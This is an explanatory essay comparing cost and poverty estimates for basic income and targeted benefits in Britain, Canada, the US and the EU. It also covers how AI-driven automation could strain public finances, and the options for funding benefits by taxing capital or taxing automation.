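Over two years without work, £230 a month comes to £5,520. In the earlier example, that is more than twice the £2,484 that the British payroll manager gets from jobseeker's allowance, but only about half of the £10,198 that the single colleague gets in basic Universal Credit. The colleague could also lose help with rent.

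### A poverty-level basic income for Britain

Widerquist and Arndt (2023), in *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, simulate a much larger payment of £8,040 a year for each adult and half as much for each child. With no other income, two adults living together would be at the poverty line, and a person living alone would be about £2,700 a year below it. Everyone who gains from the scheme would pay 50% tax on every pound of other income.

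Widerquist and Arndt estimate the net cost of a basic income at £45 billion a year in 2019–20 prices, or 2% of national income. This is less than a tenth of the gross cost. They calculate the net cost in four steps.

| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Pay everyone | £472 billion |
| Subtract what people pay back in tax | £139 billion |
| Subtract the benefits that the scheme abolishes | £10 billion |
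| Add the income tax that people who gain would no longer pay under the old rules | £45 billion |

The second step uses the ordinary definition of net cost. The third removes more than nine-tenths of what is left and is more open to dispute. The scheme abolishes most means-tested benefits and all contributory ones, including the state pension, but keeps housing support and most disability and carers' benefits. The full new state pension was about £8,770 in 2019–20, more than the basic income. Widerquist and Arndt compensate anyone in the poorest fifth of households who would lose, at a cost of only £15 million, but not people in other households who would lose.

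The £45 billion also leaves out a large loss of revenue. Because the scheme abolishes contributory benefits, Widerquist and Arndt cancel national insurance contributions "without replacement". They count the savings on pensions but not the lost contributions, which raised more than £140 billion that year. The government would need to find that money too, probably from people with higher incomes. The scheme could still be feasible, but £45 billion is a poor guide to how much other taxes would have to rise.

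For the payroll manager and partner, the scheme works like insurance. If the 50% rate applied to all their earnings and nothing replaced the lost contributions, they would be about £5,500 a year worse off than under existing rules while both had jobs. Once the manager had lost the job and used up jobseeker's allowance, they would be about £6,000 a year better off. Any further taxes would increase the loss and could reduce the gain.

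Widerquist and Arndt estimate that the share of people in poverty would fall from 17.9% to 5.0%, measured against the poverty line from before the scheme (60% of median income). The scheme would raise median income, and therefore the official line, by about 16%, so the official poverty rate would fall by less. Widerquist and Arndt also assume that nobody changes how much they work. Some tenants would lose more than 85 pence of each extra pound of income, because they would lose housing support on top of paying the 50% tax.

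### Six steps towards a basic income

*UBI-eh?* (2025), by Chrisp, Pearce and colleagues at the universities of Bath and Essex, estimates the cost of six reforms that would keep Universal Credit but make British benefits more like a basic income. It uses the same simulation model, UKMOD, with the rules for 2025–26, and costs the reforms first one at a time and then together.

| Reform | Cost on its own | Change in poverty rate |
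|---|---|---|
| Abolish the savings test | £1.0 billion | −0.2 points |
| Cut the Universal Credit withdrawal rate from 55% to 40% | £7.5 billion | −1.2 points |
| Raise the standard allowance to £138 a week for single people and £230 for couples | £13.4 billion | −2.9 points |
| Pay Child Benefit to high earners in full | £2.7 billion | +0.2 points |
| End the two-child limit in Universal Credit | £1.8 billion | −0.8 points |
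| Raise Child Benefit to £34.50 a week for every child | £5.3 billion | −1.0 point |

The government has since ended the two-child limit. Together, the six reforms cost £40 billion, more than the sum of their separate costs, because they interact. With a lower withdrawal rate, for example, more families receive Universal Credit, so raising the allowance costs nearly £20 billion instead of £13.4 billion. To pay for the package, the government would have to add 3 percentage points to the basic rate of income tax and 6 points to the higher rates.

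Poverty after housing costs would fall from 20.4% to 15.9%, and child poverty from 28.4% to 17.4%. Pensioner poverty would rise from 20.7% to 23.8%, although hardly any pensioners would lose money. This is because Chrisp and colleagues measure poverty against a line that moves with median income. These reforms raise the line by raising the incomes of working-age families, but leave most pensioners' incomes unchanged. Giving Child Benefit to high earners can increase poverty for the same reason.

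Abolishing the savings test is by far the cheapest step, but on its own it would do nothing for the payroll manager, because the partner earns too much. The first three reforms together would be just enough to bring the couple into Universal Credit. Their allowance would be about £997 a month, and the partner's take-home pay of £2,093 would reduce it by £837, leaving £160, less any interest on their savings. The partner would then keep only about 43 pence of each extra pound earned instead of 72 pence. The single colleague would gain more, because the standard allowance would rise from £425 to £598 a month.

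### Why the estimates differ

| | OECD, for Britain | Widerquist and Arndt | Chrisp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income for adults | £230 a month | £670 a month | None |
| Benefits abolished | Most working-age benefits | Most means-tested benefits and all contributory ones | None |
| Tax changes | No tax-free allowance | 50% tax on other income, no national insurance, further taxes unspecified | Income tax up 3 to 6 points |
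| Extra cost | None | £45 billion, without lost contributions | £40 billion |
| Poverty | Rises | 17.9% to 5.0%, old poverty line | 20.4% to 15.9%, moving line |

The results depend most on which benefits are abolished. Abolishing more of them makes a basic income look cheaper but leaves more people worse off. Widerquist and Arndt describe Malcolm Torry's approach, which keeps most existing benefits and adds a payment of roughly £3,600 a year, with modest rises in income tax. This protects people on benefits, but many of them would still have to report their income and savings.

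Cost estimates also depend on assumptions about take-up, the share of eligible people who claim a benefit, which are easier to overlook. An earlier version of *UBI-eh?* (Crisp, Pearce and Richiardi, 2024) began by registering every household for Universal Credit, ending sanctions and paying everyone what the means test allowed. These changes alone cost £12.8 billion a year, close to the £11 billion or so of unclaimed Universal Credit implied by Ghelani and colleagues' figures. It then compared every other reform with a system in which everyone already received their full entitlement. The 2025 version instead uses recent estimates of actual take-up.

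A simulation that assumes full take-up overstates how well existing benefits prevent poverty, so a basic income seems to achieve less. But it also overstates the savings from abolishing those benefits, because it counts unclaimed money that the government doesn't pay out. In Britain, the £12.8 billion in unclaimed benefits would appear to fund about £25 a month for each working-age adult, using the Institute for Fiscal Studies' costing, but this money would not be available for a basic income.

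### The British Columbia dispute

The strongest case for targeting comes from the Canadian province of British Columbia, which asked a panel of three economists, David Green, Jonathan Rhys Kesselman and Lindsay Tedds, whether it should adopt a basic income. Their 2020 report, *Covering All the Basics*, drew on 1,640 microsimulations and recommended improving existing programmes instead.

*Objection*, a page on a website that supports universal dividends from land and natural resources, summarises the panel's central comparison. A universal payment of about C$20,000 a year would cost C$51 billion and lift about 8,000 people out of poverty per billion spent. An income-tested payment with the same maximum would cost C$7.5 billion and lift more than 44,000 people out of poverty per billion.

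By these figures, the universal payment would lift roughly 410,000 people out of poverty and the income-tested one about 330,000. The universal payment would cost $43.5 billion more, which is more than $500,000 for each of the roughly 80,000 additional people lifted out of poverty. Most of the extra money would go to people who were not poor.

Senator Yuen Pau Woo replied that for the same investment an unconditional payment "can never improve on targeted outcomes". On this view, comparing results per dollar determined the panel's answer. Woo is right about the arithmetic. In the earlier example of three people, the means-tested benefit pays out $16,000, of which $12,000 goes to the person without earnings. Sharing the same $16,000 equally would give that person only $5,333.

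The result changes if both schemes have the same net cost, because each of the three people can then have the same income under either. The panel's $51 billion is therefore a fair measure of what the province would have to pay out, but it overstates how much more the universal scheme redistributes. Supporters of universal payments concede on the website that no universal payment matches a targeted one at a fixed budget.

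The panel also found that any affordable basic income needs a high withdrawal or tax rate at some income level, so a universal payment does less for work incentives than its supporters hope. Chrisp and colleagues likewise write that a government cannot at the same time raise benefits, let low earners keep more of their wages and hold down taxes on everyone else.

The panel's simulations also assume that everyone eligible claims the payment (full take-up), a weakness that Woo's point does not cover. A Canadian government evaluation found that 89.8% of eligible pensioners received a means-tested supplement in 2015, so roughly 240,000 missed out. In addition, 10–12% of Canadians do not file the tax return that many benefits require, and working-age non-filers lost $1.7 billion in 2015. If one in ten eligible people failed to claim the panel's income-tested payment, it would lift about 300,000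 people out of poverty instead of 330,000. The number lifted out of poverty per billion dollars would hardly change, because unclaimed payments cost nothing. Incomplete take-up therefore does more to weaken the claim that targeting would nearly end poverty than the claim that it is cheap.

The panel's measure counts people whose annual income falls below a line, so it misses some gains for workers displaced by automation. Replacing the payroll manager's lost income would not count as a gain, because the partner's wage keeps their household above that line.

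### Long-run effects on work and education

None of these simulations accounts for changes in people's behaviour. If higher taxes lead some people to work less, tax revenue falls, and rates must rise further to fund the same basic income. Over decades, parents and students may also invest less in skills because higher taxes reduce the reward.

*Universal Basic Income* (2024), by Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández, includes these effects in a model of the US economy in which families decide how much to work, save and spend on their children's education. Workers can lose their jobs, and people cannot borrow freely to get through bad times or pay for college. In the simulation, the government gives every household a payment at about the poverty line and raises taxes to fund it.

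Older people tend to gain. A 55-year-old without a degree receives the payment immediately and has few working years left to pay the higher taxes. Young people and later generations lose heavily. They pay the higher taxes throughout their careers, and because education brings less reward, fewer of them acquire skills that earn good wages. The tax base shrinks as they replace better-educated workers, so tax rates have to keep rising. A three-year trial that doesn't raise anyone's taxes cannot detect any of these effects.

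In the working-paper version, Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk of being out of work. The payment becomes more valuable as that risk increases, and they suggest that a basic income might help during a transition, for current workers who are too old to retrain. A temporary scheme would suit the 45-year-old payroll manager better than a permanent one. But it would need an end date that politicians could keep to while millions of voters were receiving the money.

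Other models produce a range of different results, and Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) review several of them in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* Much depends on whether education still raises earnings. A fall in college enrolment would harm the economy less than it does in Daruich and Fernández's model if AI takes over the work that graduates do, but the loss they describe would be serious if graduates remain scarce.

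### US public finances if AI raises output

Dynan and colleagues also estimate how AI could change the US federal budget over 30 years if Congress did not change the law. They start from the official forecast, in which federal debt rises from 101% of annual national income in 2026 to 175%, and add four possible effects of AI. They do not say how likely each effect is.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with forecast |
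|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points lower |
| 2 | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth of the second but reduces debt by the same amount, because the gains go to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government collects about 26% of extra income if the richest fifth earn it from the usual mix of work and capital, but only 15% if it all comes from capital. With the usual mix, the faster growth would have reduced debt by 94 points.

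Dynan and colleagues put the gross cost of paying every American $15,000 a year at more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. If capital income were taxed at 15%, it would have to rise by about $33 trillion to raise that sum, roughly the size of the US economy today. The net cost would be lower, but economic growth from AI would not raise enough revenue to fund a basic income unless Congress also raised taxes on capital.

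Replacing income only for people who lose work would cost far less than a basic income. In the fourth scenario, about 10 million people are out of work because of AI. Paying each of them $15,000 would cost around $150 billion a year, or 3% of the gross cost of paying everyone. Even after a generous allowance for the tax that a universal scheme would recover, unemployment benefits would cost less unless there were mass unemployment. But the rules would have to change, because two-thirds of these people have left the labour force and unemployment insurance pays only people who are looking for a job.

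A benefit limited to displaced workers would also do little for people who keep their jobs in the fourth scenario. AI makes the economy 35% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, but all of the extra income goes to capital owners, so these workers earn no more than they would have without AI.

### Benefits that fall behind the economy

In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Part of this is a technical assumption about spending on things like defence and roads, and part comes from benefits. The US government raises existing pensions in line with prices, for example, so they don't rise with the extra growth. If Congress later let benefits catch up, much of the budget improvement would disappear.

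Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, find a similar effect in a model of the European Union. EU governments collect about 37% of labour income and 20% of capital income. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in services such as health and education. The economy grows by about 12%, wages by 2.8% and capital income by 23%, so tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy.

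The effect on the deficit depends on spending. If public services grow with demand and cash benefits keep pace with the economy, the deficit rises by almost 0.9% of total output. Cash benefits, including pensions, start at 17.6% of output. That share falls by 2.0 percentage points if governments raise benefits only in line with prices, or by 1.5 points if benefits follow wages. Either reduction more than offsets the rise in the deficit.

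Public finances would improve because people on benefits would fall behind everyone who owned capital. Suppose a claimant receives £425 a month before this growth. Afterwards, the benefit would still be £425 in real terms if it rose with prices, £437 if it rose with wages and about £479 if it rose with the value of output. Britain normally raises Universal Credit in line with prices, so it would become a smaller share of the economy without an announced cut.

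A basic income has the same problem if it rises only with prices. Linking it to output would let recipients share in growth automatically but would also remove the saving. Unemployment insurance that replaces a share of previous wages keeps up with wages at first, but maximum payments can lag for years, as Florida's $275 a week has.

The European model assumes that everyone stays employed, so it leaves out the cost of supporting people without work. Its main scenario also assumes that Europeans own the new capital. If foreign investors own all of it and pay their taxes in their own countries, the deficit rises by 2.9 points instead of 0.9. A country that imports its AI could therefore have particular trouble paying for any kind of benefit.

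### Paying for a basic income when wages shrink

The Finnish social policy researcher Pasi Moisio objects that supporters often justify a basic income by predicting the end of work, yet propose to fund it by taxing work. If the prediction is right, the tax revenue would run out when people needed the basic income.

Suppose the average adult has an income of $30,000, of which 60% comes from wages and the rest from capital. AI then raises average income by 12% but cuts the wage share to 40%. The table gives the tax rates needed for a basic income of $12,000 and for means-tested benefits that cost $2,000 per adult, assuming the number of claimants stays the same.

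| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average wages per adult | $18,000 | $13,440 |
| Average income per adult, including capital | $30,000 | $33,600 |
| Tax on wages to fund the basic income | 67% | 89% |
| Tax on wages to fund the means-tested benefits | 11% | 15% |
| Tax on all income to fund the basic income | 40% | 36% |

Moisio's objection rules out a basic income funded only by taxes on wages, since few people would work for 11 cents on the dollar. But the objection applies only to the tax. The government could afford the same basic income more easily if it taxed capital as heavily as wages.

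Existing benefits have the same problem on a smaller scale. American states fund unemployment insurance through payroll taxes, and Britain funds contributory benefits through national insurance, which is also charged on earnings. In the example, doubling the number of claimants would raise the wage tax needed for means-tested benefits from 15% to 30%. A basic income would cost the same when people lost their jobs, but the wage tax would raise less. A government that expects wages to shrink needs a source of revenue other than wages for either system.

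*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* recommends taxing capital to fund a basic income. Giving everyone the same sum leaves the dollar gaps between them unchanged, so how far a basic income reduces those gaps depends on who pays for it. In the paper's most extreme scenario, AI can do all essential work, and almost all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. A tax on AI services might raise a lot at first, but it would matter less as competition shifted income from software to the machines that run it. In this scenario, a basic income linked to capital income would keep growing with the economy.

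Owners can move capital abroad or hide profits, so the paper argues that governments would need to coordinate. Owners would also have a reason to lobby against linking the payment to their profits. The alternative is to give everyone shares in the capital, which the paper calls universal basic capital. The dividends would rise automatically with profits. People would have to be barred from selling their shares, or those who needed cash would soon lose the income. But the shares would help someone laid off this year only if they already paid a substantial dividend, and the dividend would fall when profits fell.

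Even a well-funded basic income would not stop companies from replacing too many workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how competition could lead them to do so. Suppose ten companies sell to the same customers, and one can save £15,000 a year by automating a job. The worker cannot find another job and spends less, which costs the ten companies £20,000 in profit, or £2,000 each. The company that automates gains £13,000, but the ten together lose £5,000. If all ten automate a job, they all end up worse off, and so do their former workers.

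A basic income supports the worker's spending, but the worker receives it with or without the job. Automating the job therefore still saves the company £15,000 and costs it £2,000. Unemployment benefits would reduce the damage to sales, because they start when the wage stops, but the company would still profit from the layoff. In the model, a tax on profits does not prevent the layoff either, because it reduces the company's gain without turning it into a loss. A tax of £18,000 on each automated job, equal to the harm to the other nine companies in the example, would lead the first company to keep the worker.

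The model matters less if displaced workers soon find other jobs, since their spending then recovers. An automation tax would also be hard to collect, because officials would have to decide what counts as an automated job. And the more layoffs it prevented, the less money it would raise for people who had already lost their work.
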